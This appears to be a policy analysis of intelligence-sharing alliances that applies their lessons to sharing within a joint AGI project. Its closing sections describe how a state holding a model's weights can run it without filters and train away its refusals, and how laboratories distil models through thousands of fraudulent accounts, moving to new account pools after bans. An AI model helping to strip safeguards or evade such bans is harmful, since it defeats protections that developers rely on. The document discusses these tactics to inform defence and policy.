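Intelligence also differs from ordinary goods in that the supplier keeps its copy. Once the NSA has written a report for American readers, it loses little by sending it to New Zealand, apart from the risk of a leak. The NSA can therefore supply 99 reports for every one it receives without giving up much, provided it trusts the recipient. The risk of a leak is a good reason to send fewer reports to a partner it trusts less.

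### Supervision and trust

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Walsh explains unequal partnerships by the risk of cheating. A supplier can invent intelligence, withhold it or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass secrets to another state, or lose them to a spy. States often discourage cheating by damaging the cheat's reputation, but an intelligence service can't easily accuse a partner in public without revealing what they shared.

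Walsh argues that states solve this problem through hierarchy. The stronger state interprets the agreement, monitors the weaker one's work and punishes breaches. The weaker state accepts this because it gets intelligence, money or protection it could not get on better terms. Both sides will prefer such an arrangement if cooperation is valuable, cheating would do serious harm and supervision would not take too many resources.

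Walsh's clearest case is the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who worked for the US Army after the war and then for the CIA. The Americans financed much of its work. Even after West Germany was founded in 1949, the CIA kept staff in every department and received all the reports. It also insisted on knowing the employees' names, which caused particular friction. The organization left American control only when it became the BND, after West Germany joined NATO in 1955. In return, the new state got American money, listening posts and political support. Walsh notes that the Americans could have done all the spying themselves, but they judged that local experts were worth the risk.

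West Germany is an easy case for the theory, though. It was occupied and then depended heavily on American protection, so its acceptance shows little about what a state with other options would tolerate.

Walsh also finds hierarchy in the American relationship with Britain, but he wrote before the two governments released their agreement in 2010, and he assumed that it assigned each party a region of the world. The released papers set out a general principle that neither party has sole responsibility for a major task, and the same rules bind both countries. His theory of hierarchy fits Canada, Australia and New Zealand better, since they had to accept joint security regulations that they had not negotiated as parties.

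Pepijn Tuinier, a former Dutch officer, reached a different view after 47 interviews with senior intelligence professionals from national services and European Union bodies. In *The social ties that bind*, Tuinier (2025) found that cooperation in the EU depended on personal relations more often than the usual picture of cold bargaining suggests. He defines trust as a willingness to set aside one's vulnerability because one has positive expectations of a partner, based on the partner's perceived ability, integrity and goodwill. Officials thought poorly of the EU's ability in intelligence, but goodwill between people helped cooperation the most.

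Shared values also mattered more than Tuinier had expected. In Leiden University's *Friendship crucial in intelligence service cooperation* (2025), he described services as willing to grant each other something and as believing the other side would do the same. A partner that believes this has less reason to count reports, because it expects help when it needs it.

Walsh and Tuinier disagree about supervision. Walsh argues that it makes cooperation possible between states that distrust each other. Tuinier accepts that strict hierarchy reduces risk but warns that it can stifle cooperation based on trust. Both could be right about the cases they studied. The Americans had reason to fear that Soviet agents had penetrated the Gehlen Organization, and a mistake could have exposed their sources. The EU bodies mostly combine intelligence that national services have chosen to send them and have no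 special means of collecting their own, so less is at stake if someone misjudges a colleague.

Tuinier's evidence also comes from people describing their own profession, who may prefer to see themselves as loyal colleagues rather than traders. He does not claim that calculation is unimportant, and he found that national interests still dominate the formal exchange. His work therefore gives less support to the idea that trust can replace a worthwhile exchange than to the idea that trust makes one easier.

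### When a partner should join

A partner's choice can be written as an inequality. Let R be the value of what it receives, C its costs and risks, and S the value of what it could have alone. It should join if

R − C > S

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would receive benefits worth 40 and bear burdens worth 15 if it joined, and would have 10 if it stayed out. It joins because its net gain of 25 is more than 10. The burdens could include money, supervision, the intelligence it hands over and the danger of exposure.

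How much the core receives does not appear in this inequality. If the Five Eyes gain 100, or 1,000, the partner still does better by joining. But some states care about relative gains as well as absolute ones, either because they find the difference unfair or because they fear that the core will use its lead against them. Let G be the core's gain and k the weight that the partner gives to the gap:

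R − C − k(G − R) > S

With G at 100, the gap is 60. If k is 0.3, the partner subtracts 18 from its net gain of 25 and is left with 7. That is less than 10, so it refuses, even though the offer has not changed. With these numbers, it joins only if k is below 0.25.

A partner can also become dissatisfied without losing anything, if the core's gain rises while its own stays the same. Suppose k, the weight the partner gives to the gap between the two gains, is 0.15. When the core gains 100, the gap is 60, so the partner subtracts 9 and is left with 16, which is enough for it to join. If the core's gain then rises to 150, the gap grows to 110. The partner now subtracts 16.5 and is left with 8.5, which is less than it would get by leaving.

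However, this calculation counts the gap only if the state joins. A state that fears the core's lead may fear it just as much from outside. If the core would have 100 either way, a state that stays out has 10 and faces a gap of 90. With k at 0.3, staying out is worth 10 − 27 = −17 and joining is worth 7, so the state should join after all. Refusing because of the gap makes sense mainly if the state objects to unequal treatment within the group, or if its own contribution accounts for much of the core's gain.

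Walsh's supervision raises C, but it can also raise R, because the core will share more with a partner it can check. Personal trust of the kind Tuinier describes should lower C, and perhaps k as well. Robson offers another reason for k to be small among allies, which is that both gain an advantage over outside states.

### Japan, Germany and France

Japan is the clearest case of a state that declined an invitation. According to an NSA document of March 2007, described by The Intercept, Japan refused to join the Pacific group because it thought the accidental disclosure of its membership was "too high a risk". This was an objection to C, the costs and risks, and the document does not suggest that Japan minded how much the Five Eyes would gain.

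Japan also had less to gain from joining the group because it already had a bilateral relationship with the NSA. Members could learn surveillance techniques and get information about their region, but Japan could stay out and keep its existing relationship, with fewer foreign agencies knowing about it. Japan did not object to every multilateral arrangement, since it joined the January 2020 data exchange with the Five Eyes, France and South Korea.

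Some European states seem to have minded their position more, but they tried to improve it. Germany was reportedly annoyed over the Nine Eyes, but it kept working with the NSA and soon joined the Afghan coalition. The official in the SIDtoday interview described a European partner that had become much more open about its own capabilities and techniques since the election of a pro-American president, and that hoped to deepen the collaboration. The country is unnamed in the interview, but France, which elected Nicolas Sarkozy in 2007 and reached its data-exchange deal with the NSA in 2011, fits the description.

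If that partner was France, unequal access led it to offer more in the hope of a better deal. An inner circle can benefit from this, as long as outsiders believe they can move up. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a few remarks and reports about two governments that already gained a lot from working with the Americans.

### Maximator as an alternative

States can also improve the intelligence they would have without the Five Eyes by working with each other. The European alliance Maximator, named in 1979, began as a Danish proposal, according to Jacobs's *Maximator* (2020), the article that revealed it. Satellite interception required large investments, and the members wanted to divide the work and solve technical problems together. Jacobs relied on Dutch sources and documents, but some of the evidence is German. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes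 a BND employee's handwritten note with details of two such alliances.

Jacobs gives cost and technical difficulty as the motives for Maximator, and its members kept working with the NSA, so the alliance does not appear to have been a revolt by states left outside the Five Eyes. It also depended partly on an American operation. The CIA and the BND secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold weakened machines to governments around the world. The BND gave its Maximator partners the machines' algorithms.

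The alliance also gave its members something to offer the Five Eyes. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, GCHQ could not read messages from the Crypto AG machines that the Argentine navy and diplomats used. According to a Dutch source, a Dutch specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, then left the British to work out how to break the cipher. According to a BND account, however, Britain got its solutions from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first.

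Maximator left Belgium out because the country lacked the necessary skills. No member warned Belgium about the weakened machines, and it bought some, so both Maximator and the Five Eyes could read the messages it sent with them. An excluded state can therefore lose more than the benefits of membership, because the members may use their shared knowledge against it. This lowers S, what the state has alone, and makes even a poor offer of membership more attractive.

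### Who agreed to the terms

The joining inequality assumes that somebody weighs the costs and benefits for the whole country. Critics can reply that very few people could do so. The official in the SIDtoday interview said that in many partner capitals, few senior officials outside defence and intelligence knew of any signals relationship with the NSA. The official gave this as one reason politics so rarely disrupted the relationships.

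SVT's *Read the Snowden documents from the NSA* reports that Sweden's cooperation began in 1954, while successive governments told the public that the country was neutral. So Swedish voters could not weigh the intelligence their country gained against the risk to its neutrality. Even a prime minister might know little. New Zealand's David Lange complained of this after a journalist's book revealed the extent of his country's commitments.

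A signals agency gets equipment, training and standing with its peers from such a deal, while the rest of the country bears much of the political risk. The agency's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the country as a whole is better off. Personal trust between officers does not solve this, and may make it worse if officers feel more loyal to foreign colleagues than to the ministers who are supposed to direct them.

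Partners also may not have known how unequal the terms were. The NSA marked the paragraph with the 80-to-1 ratio for release to the Five Eyes, but not to Turkey. Turkish officials knew what they received, but perhaps not what the Five Eyes received from the same site. They could have judged R, C and S reasonably well but known little about G.

New Zealand's experience partly answers the objection. Its government published the review with the 99-to-1 figure in 2016, three years after the Snowden disclosures, and the country stayed in the Five Eyes. By then, citizens could debate a partnership that had once been hidden even from a prime minister. But the agencies themselves supplied the figures, and the reviewers were asked to examine the laws governing the agencies, not whether New Zealand should remain a member.

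## Cut-offs, leaks and spying among partners

A state that joins an intelligence partnership has to guess how much intelligence it will keep receiving. The supplier may stop sending it during a quarrel. Somebody in another member state may leak shared intelligence, and the partners may spy on each other throughout. All of this has happened, even within the Five Eyes.

### New Zealand after 1985

In February 1985 New Zealand refused to let the USS Buchanan, an American destroyer, into its ports. The Labour government, elected the year before, wanted to keep out ships that ran on nuclear power or might carry nuclear weapons, and the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether the Buchanan carried such weapons. Within days the United States cut its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*.

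Some of the less visible ties survived. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) draws on an unpublished history by Colin Hanson, the first director of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals agency. Hanson wrote that some influential people in Washington wanted to end all intelligence ties. Lincoln Faurer, then director of the NSA, was among those who argued that a complete break would damage the arrangements of all five countries.

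The United States still reduced New Zealand's access sharply. According to Alexandra Neems, a researcher whom Filer cites, the NSA asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from whatever they sent to Wellington. The GCSB also lost its place at a regional signals conference.

The GCSB kept sharing its own intercepts with its allies. In 1985–86 its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages from French, Soviet, Japanese and many other targets. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, the agency also asked the NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephone addresses in Paris. Filer does not say how they responded.

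The cut hurt New Zealand but did not change its anti-nuclear policy. David Lange, the prime minister, said the cut threatened the country's ability to keep watch over the South Pacific, according to Time's *A Rise in the Temperature*. In October 1986 the military chiefs took their worries about the policy to members of parliament (The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand military says defense rift with US hurts*). Lange had refused a personal appeal from the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, that June (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*). In August the United States suspended its duty to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their 1951 treaty with Australia, until New Zealand took "adequate corrective measures", according to a joint statement printed in the newspaper article *U.S. suspends treaty tie*. New Zealand's parliament put the ban into law in 1987, and the law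 is still in force.

New Zealand reacted by becoming less dependent. The government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987, partly because of the dispute, it decided to build a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications. The station opened in September 1989. It raised the value of what New Zealand could have alone (S in the joining inequality) and gave the country more to trade when relations improved.

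In August 2005 the United States let New Zealand join a naval exercise off Singapore, which AFP's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005) described as a possible first sign of a thaw. American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 date the full return of intelligence sharing to August 2009, so some restrictions may have lasted 24 years without achieving their stated aim. Washington may also have wanted to discourage other allies from copying New Zealand's ban. The cut could have done that, but it's hard to know how many governments decided against a ban because of it.

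### Ukraine in March 2025

Ukraine was not an NSA third party in 2013, but after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 it received more American intelligence than almost any other country outside NATO. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Zelenskyy quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office. Within days, the United States froze arms deliveries and much of its intelligence sharing with Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the pauses would end once it was clear that Zelenskyy was committed to peace, according to the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*.

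Ukrainian forces stopped receiving coordinates for long-range strikes. One Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region last received coordinates on 3 March. Another said that for roughly a month, at least one unit firing American HIMARS rockets had received none for targets more than about 40 miles behind the front, so some restrictions may have begun before the quarrel. DW's *US firm blocks access to satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the satellite company Maxar also disabled Ukraine's access to imagery that the US government paid for.

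Accounts differ on what intelligence sharing continued during the pause. One person familiar with the pause told reporters that the United States was still sending information to protect Ukrainian troops under attack. But Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that the pause affected information used to warn of drone and missile strikes. Ukraine still had its own drones, radio intercepts and two satellites, as well as one satellite from Germany and some help from France. The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* compares these resources with nearly 250 American military satellites.

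The pause lasted about a week. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same, and the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately (President of Ukraine's *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (2025)). By 2026 sharing was back to its earlier peak, according to Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, which cites Politico.

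The pause appears to have worked for the supplier, but the arms freeze happened at the same time, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Ukraine also conceded fairly little, because the concession bound it only if Russia accepted too. The pause may have done great harm. One Ukrainian officer estimated that hundreds of Ukrainians died because of it, and Russian troops regained ground in Kursk, though they might have regained some of it anyway.

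A simple comparison helps to explain why Ukraine made a concession and New Zealand did not. Let L be what the recipient loses from a cut, and V the value it places on the policy that the supplier wants it to drop. It should give way if

L > V

For a country under attack, L can be very large within days. New Zealand was at peace and had years to adjust, and its government valued the nuclear ban highly. The supplier's leverage also weakens over time, since L falls as the recipient builds stations or finds other partners.

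### The missing warnings of October 2026

American satellites can detect a Russian ballistic missile launch almost at once, and American officials have passed such warnings to Ukraine in the past. On the night of 12–13 October 2026, five missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded. Zelenskyy said Ukraine had received no warning from its partners, while Trump said the United States had not stopped sharing intelligence (PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026)).

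The United States and Ukraine were in another dispute, over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for record diesel prices in the United States. On 12 October CNN reported that the United States had threatened to suspend intelligence sharing, and European purchases of American weapons for Ukraine, unless the strikes stopped (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026)). Two days later the Washington Post reported a threat to cut off everything immediately.

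In an interview published on 18 October, Zelenskyy said that US missile warnings had failed to arrive during three days of ballistic attacks but were working again (Hourani, 2026, *US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says*). Hours later, Kyiv received no warning of the first of two more waves. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any pause and pointed to a software problem in Ukraine's early-warning system (Katola, 2026, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*). On 20 October, Zelenskyy again said the warnings were back (Murdoch, 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*).

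It is still unclear whether the United States withheld the warnings on purpose. The threats make it plausible, and the American explanations varied. Ukrainian officials heard at different times that the Americans had not seen a launch and that there had been a "failure", perhaps because of the weather. But Zelenskyy said on 13 October that Ukraine had not struck a refinery for two days. If that was true, the first missing warning came after Ukraine had already done what Washington wanted, which makes it less likely that the United States was punishing Ukraine.

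Lastovyria (2026), in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, quotes Bohdan Dolintse, an aviation expert who doubts the technical explanation because missile warnings, launch detection and the Starlink satellite internet service all failed at once. But somebody had restricted Starlink's speed, so that problem was not a chance failure. Warning and detection also depend on each other, so one fault could stop both. The coincidence is therefore weaker evidence against a technical fault than Dolintse suggests, though a government willing to restrict Starlink might have been willing to restrict warnings too.

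In March 2025 the United States announced its pause and said roughly what would end it. A supplier that denies a cut avoids some of the blame, but the recipient can't be sure what it must do to restore the supply. After an open threat, even a real fault looks like punishment. Officials reported no October halt in intelligence for Ukrainian military operations, so if this was a cut, it was narrow.

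### Allies that held material back from the United States

Partners have also limited what they share with the United States. In November 2025, Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence about reports that three countries had done so. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the British case and also covers Canada.

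| Country | What it reportedly did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stopped sending intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, from about early October 2025 | Officials believed that American strikes on the boats were illegal |
| Canada | Kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use its intelligence for the strikes | It did not want to help kill the crews |
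| Colombia | Ordered police intelligence to suspend dealings with American security agencies, on 11 November 2025 | The strikes on boats |
| Netherlands | Held back some material, including some on Russia | Fears about human rights and the political use of intelligence |

For years, Britain had helped the US find drug boats so that the Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the US military began to destroy the boats instead. According to anonymous sources, Britain then stopped helping, but Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, disputed this (Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes* (2025)). Yvette Cooper, the British Foreign Secretary, said that sharing within the long-standing Five Eyes frameworks continued, according to Great Driffield Radio. Her statement could be true even if Britain had stopped sending one type of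 intelligence.

The strikes continued, and the number of people killed rose from 76 when news of the British decision came out to 83 when Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* appeared. Rubio said nothing had happened to impede American operations. But Britain reportedly wanted to avoid taking part in the strikes, which only required keeping its own intelligence out of them. The article argues that states have a legal obligation to withhold such intelligence.

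Canada's condition was less disruptive, because arrests at sea could continue with its help. But once the Americans knew where a boat was, Canada had to trust them not to bomb it. Britain's approach carried less of that risk, but it meant giving up the arrests too.

The Dutch case was broader and more gradual. The heads of the two Dutch services said that developments in the United States had directly shaped their intelligence ties for the first time (DutchNews). They did not announce an end date, and American policy did not visibly change. In 2026 Peter Reesink, the head of Dutch military intelligence, still described the relationship as strong but said that Europe needed to become self-reliant (Deutsch). The civilian service, the AIVD (2026), wrote in its annual report that its work with European partners had grown so much in 2025 that it could be called a tipping point. The Atlantic Council's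 *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a similar trend towards autonomy among American allies generally.

### Why a cut costs both sides

A supplier that stops sending reports can lose what it gets in return. New Zealand kept supplying intercepts after 1985, and a complete break would have put that supply at risk. Ukraine gave the Americans a great deal of data on how American weapons perform in a modern war, and a Ukrainian officer called that experience "priceless". Ukrainian officials also told Washington what was happening in Moscow.

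A cut-off in intelligence sharing is more disruptive the more closely two agencies work together. By the 1980s the NSA and GCHQ were dividing collection and analysis target by target. If either had withdrawn, the other would have lacked the staff and equipment to cover the targets it had left to its partner, and could not have filled the gaps quickly.

Reports that mix several countries' intelligence also make it harder to cut off one partner. When the NSA asked Britain, Canada and Australia to remove American content from what they sent to New Zealand, it created work for three agencies that had no part in the dispute. As with release markings, the reports that draw on the most sources are the hardest to pass on. If half of all sources were American and each report drew on four at random, only about 6 per cent of reports would contain no American material, and agencies would have to edit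 or withhold the rest.

These costs give a supplier good reasons not to cut off a close partner completely, and they probably explain why Faurer defended the link with New Zealand. But integration protects the two sides unequally, because it also raises L for a small partner that has come to rely on others. The GCSB acknowledged that it could not have carried the burden if it had lost all American help with collection. A partner is safest when cutting it off would cause the supplier to lose something it couldn't easily replace.

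### India's leaks and the leaks from the core

India joined the NSA's Pacific group a few months before gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008. The NSA was sending India selected top-secret material, including interrogation reports and recordings of intercepted phone calls. According to The Intercept, India leaked some of this material in the weeks after the attack, so often that the NSA's desk officer complained it sometimes seemed to happen daily. The NSA held meetings and gave repeated warnings, but it was not satisfied and limited the top-secret material India received.

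India kept some access. The NSA had analysts in the country and still hoped that the Indian agencies would mature, and India was still in the Pacific group in 2013. An advantage of graded access is that a supplier can respond to a breach by moving a partner down a step.

The best-known leaks from the Five Eyes were much larger:

- Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. Delisle worked at a base in Halifax with access to a network that the five countries shared, and passed material to Russia for more than four years. The Canadian police made the arrest in January 2012, after a warning from the FBI, and a court imposed a 20-year sentence in 2013.
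- Edward Snowden's leak of 2013 included about 58,000 highly classified British documents, according to the British government.
- Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group. They covered the war in Ukraine and what American agencies had learned about allies such as South Korea and Israel. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, and a court imposed a 15-year sentence in November 2024.

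Neither Canada nor the United States lost its place in the Five Eyes. This is partly fair, since both prosecuted the people responsible, whereas India kept leaking after several warnings. Power and dependence probably mattered too. Snowden, an American contractor, exposed many British secrets, but GCHQ could hardly have cut off the NSA without crippling its own work.

A core member can still respond to a leak with a smaller cut-off. In May 2017 a bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, and American newspapers soon printed the bomber's name and photographs of bomb fragments. British police stopped giving American officials information about the investigation, but signals intelligence sharing continued. The police resumed sharing about a day later, after receiving assurances.

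### How the risk grows with the number of readers

An inner circle can have very trustworthy staff and still leak more than an outer partner, because so many more people have access. Suppose each of n people has a probability p of leaking in a given year. The probability that one particular person does not leak is 1 − p, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

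1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, an invented figure, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1% |
| 10,000 | About 10% |
| 100,000 | About 63% |

The risk also accumulates over time. For 10,000 people over ten years it is again about 63 per cent.

If an outer partner gives 1,000 people access, and each is ten times as likely to leak as someone in the core, the partner's yearly risk of a leak is about 10 per cent. The risk for a core with 100,000 people is 63 per cent, because it has so many more people who could leak. In 2013 well over a million people in the United States were eligible for access to top-secret information, though no single document was open to all of them.

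The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true: everyone has the same p, p doesn't change as the group grows, and one person's decision doesn't affect another's. If people differ, the term (1 − p)^n becomes the product of each person's probability of not leaking, and a few careless or angry people can account for most of the risk. People at the same base also share guards, computers and supervisors, so weak supervision there could lead to several leaks, while a well-run base might have none for decades. For a given average p, this clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula suggests, but it makes a bad year worse.

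The formula also counts leaks without measuring how much damage each one does. Delisle, Snowden and Teixeira could each copy a lot because their jobs gave them wide access to computer systems. India could leak only what the NSA had decided to send. Limiting each person's access therefore reduces the damage from a leak even if it doesn't change p.

The comparison supports limiting how many people within the core have access. A supplier that admits only close allies but gives 100,000 of their officials the same database has dealt with only part of the problem. The record does not show that inner circles are safer overall. It also does not show that their staff are less reliable, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many people in India had access to the American material, and because spying is harder to notice than a newspaper leak. Delisle sold secrets to Russia for years, and some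 spies are never caught.

### Crypto AG

The Five Eyes have an informal understanding, with exceptions, that they don't target each other's citizens. Other allies have less protection. In the longest-running example, the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly sold weakened cipher machines through Crypto AG, a company they bought in 1970 that had customers in more than 120 countries. The BND left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

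The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the details in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories. The two owners had disagreed about spying on allies. The Germans were surprised at how readily the Americans spied on fellow NATO members, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The CIA also pushed for the Dutch company Philips to sell weakened cipher machines to Turkey, against the wishes of both the BND and the Dutch codebreakers. Turkey was an NSA partner at the time, and the NSA might have been able to read intelligence that Turkey sent over its own cipher machines.

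Some customers had suspicions long before 2020. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months. Bühler apparently did not know about the company's secret owners. The BND withdrew in 1993, partly because it feared exposure.

When the full story came out, the consequences for the United States and Germany were mild. Switzerland suspended export licences for a successor company, and a parliamentary committee found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993 and benefited from it. Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey did not publicly cut intelligence ties. By then most of the machines and messages were old, and each government would have lost current intelligence by protesting about something it could no longer prevent.

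### The Danish cables

Denmark's military intelligence service gave the NSA access to internet cables that cross the country. In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several other European media organisations reported that the NSA had used this access between 2012 and 2014 to spy on politicians and officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Their sources knew of an internal Danish investigation that had examined the phone numbers and other search terms the NSA had used.

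All four target countries belonged to SIGINT Seniors Europe, along with Denmark and the United States. The NSA's limited promise to spare the citizens of countries that host its cable programmes does not cover people in neighbouring countries. DR had reported in 2020 that the NSA also searched for information on Danish ministries and a Danish arms company.

President Macron of France said that such spying was unacceptable between allies, and Merkel agreed. Sweden and Norway demanded explanations. The Danish government had suspended the head of the service and other officials in August 2020, after a watchdog criticised the service, but a commission of judges later cleared it of wrongdoing. None of the target countries announced a break with Danish or American intelligence.

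Germany had reacted more strongly to earlier revelations. After reports in October 2013 that the NSA had monitored Merkel's phone, the German government sought an agreement against mutual spying and did not get one. In July 2014, after German investigators uncovered suspected American informants, it told the CIA's chief representative in Berlin to leave. In May 2015 the BND stopped giving the NSA internet data from its station at Bad Aibling because the Americans would not justify their search terms, and it resumed in January 2016. By then German journalists had found that the BND had spied on allied governments too, which made the official outrage harder to sustain.

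### France and Israel as collectors

Partners also spy on the United States. A leaked NSA extract published by the ACLU, an American civil rights group, names France and Israel among those that do. France used technical means to spy on the US Department of Defense. Israel wanted to learn American positions on the Middle East, and a National Intelligence Estimate, an assessment on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies, ranked its intelligence service as the third most aggressive against the United States. The same extract calls the Israelis "extraordinarily good" signals intelligence partners.

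In November 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who had sold Israel a large quantity of secret documents. Israel apologised and said it had closed the unit responsible. A court sentenced Pollard to life in prison, but intelligence cooperation between the United States and Israel continued and later grew. Under a memorandum from about 2009, which the Guardian published in 2013, the NSA gave Israel raw intercepts that could include Americans' communications.

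The NSA could treat Israel as both a partner and a threat because it chose what to send and could guard the rest. It evidently thought ending the exchange would harm it more than the spying did, especially as Israel would probably have kept spying anyway.

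## What can be divided in an AI project

A joint AGI project could grade access as the NSA did with Israel only if it had parts that members could share separately. It would have at least eight:

| What the project could share | What a recipient can do with it | Can the supplier take it back? | Nearest counterpart in intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the whole model | No | A codebreaking machine that the partner can duplicate |
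| Training methods | Build better models, if it has the chips and data | No | A way of breaking a type of cipher |
| Training data | Train models, and look for harmful material that someone planted | No | Raw intercept |
| Safety research | Make its own models safer, and sometimes more capable | No | Advice on protecting its own communications |
| Test results | Learn what a model can do and where it fails | No, but they go out of date | A finished report |
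| Computing power | Train and run models | Yes, if the supplier hosts the chips | Equipment on loan |
| The right to adapt a model | Fit it to local work, and perhaps remove its safeguards | Yes, if the supplier keeps the weights | NSA searches for terms that Sweden supplied |
| Query access | Get answers to its own questions | Yes, except for answers already given | Decryption of messages that the partner sends in |

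Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means training it further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. The supplier can do this for a member and keep the new weights.

The less a recipient could still do with something once help stopped, the easier it is to share. By that measure, query access is the easiest to share, weights and methods are the hardest, and computing power falls in between. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a US-led project of allied states could pass its older chips to licensed bodies in member states once it had newer ones. Members would then own useful machines but stay a generation behind.

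### Where the comparison fails

An ally that receives a report about one warship has to ask again to learn about a second, and the supplier can refuse. A state with a copy of an AI model's weights can ask the model anything for as long as it likes, without the supplier knowing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The supplier cannot recall the copy or find out how many others exist. The copy loses value as newer models appear, much as a report does over time, but if it could help someone attack a computer network last year, it can still do so now.

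An official can also cut a paragraph out of a report and send an ally the rest. Nobody can reliably remove one source's contribution from a model's weights, because training spreads what the model learns from each source across billions of numbers. Under the rule for combined documents, if Japan contributed data that France may not see, France could not have the weights at all. Members would have to clear their contributions for everyone in advance, or keep the sensitive ones out of the shared model.

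A supplier that keeps the weights can filter the model's answers, which partly substitutes for the tear line. For example, it could block some users' questions about designing viruses or about one member's armed forces. But the filter works only while the supplier runs the model, because a state that holds the weights can run the model without the filter and train away the model's tendency to refuse.

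### Distillation

The supplier can end query access in seconds, but the answers it has already given can be used to train another model. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, saves the answers and trains their own model to produce similar ones. AI companies do this openly with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A signals agency that decrypts messages for a partner runs a similar risk.

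*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Before extra training, it solved under 1 per cent of the school-level maths problems in a standard test. Training on questions and final answers raised this to about 3 per cent, while training on worked solutions from three leading commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The gains on a harder maths test were much smaller, with a best result of 16 per cent, against 11 per cent for training on final answers alone. The small model may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic and needed only to learn to write out its working, so the first test probably overstates how much ability the copier gains.

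OpenAI has complained of unauthorised distillation since early 2025, and the known scale has since grown. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published its first figures in February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and another 23 million to Moonshot.

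The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI have made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the advisory, six Chinese firms have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, and distillation is the core of their strategy.

These accounts come from a competitor of the Chinese laboratories and from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The disclosures also don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. In *"How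 many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say only that distillation's influence is plausibly significant.

Distillation has not made the copies equal to the originals. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary from December, reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a general index of ability and the leading American model scored 65. The index had become harder in October, and a Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world on the old version fell sharply on the new one. The gap might have been wider without distillation, so it probably does leak some of a model's ability, but only part.

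### Can a supplier stop the copying?

Banning accounts has not been enough. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

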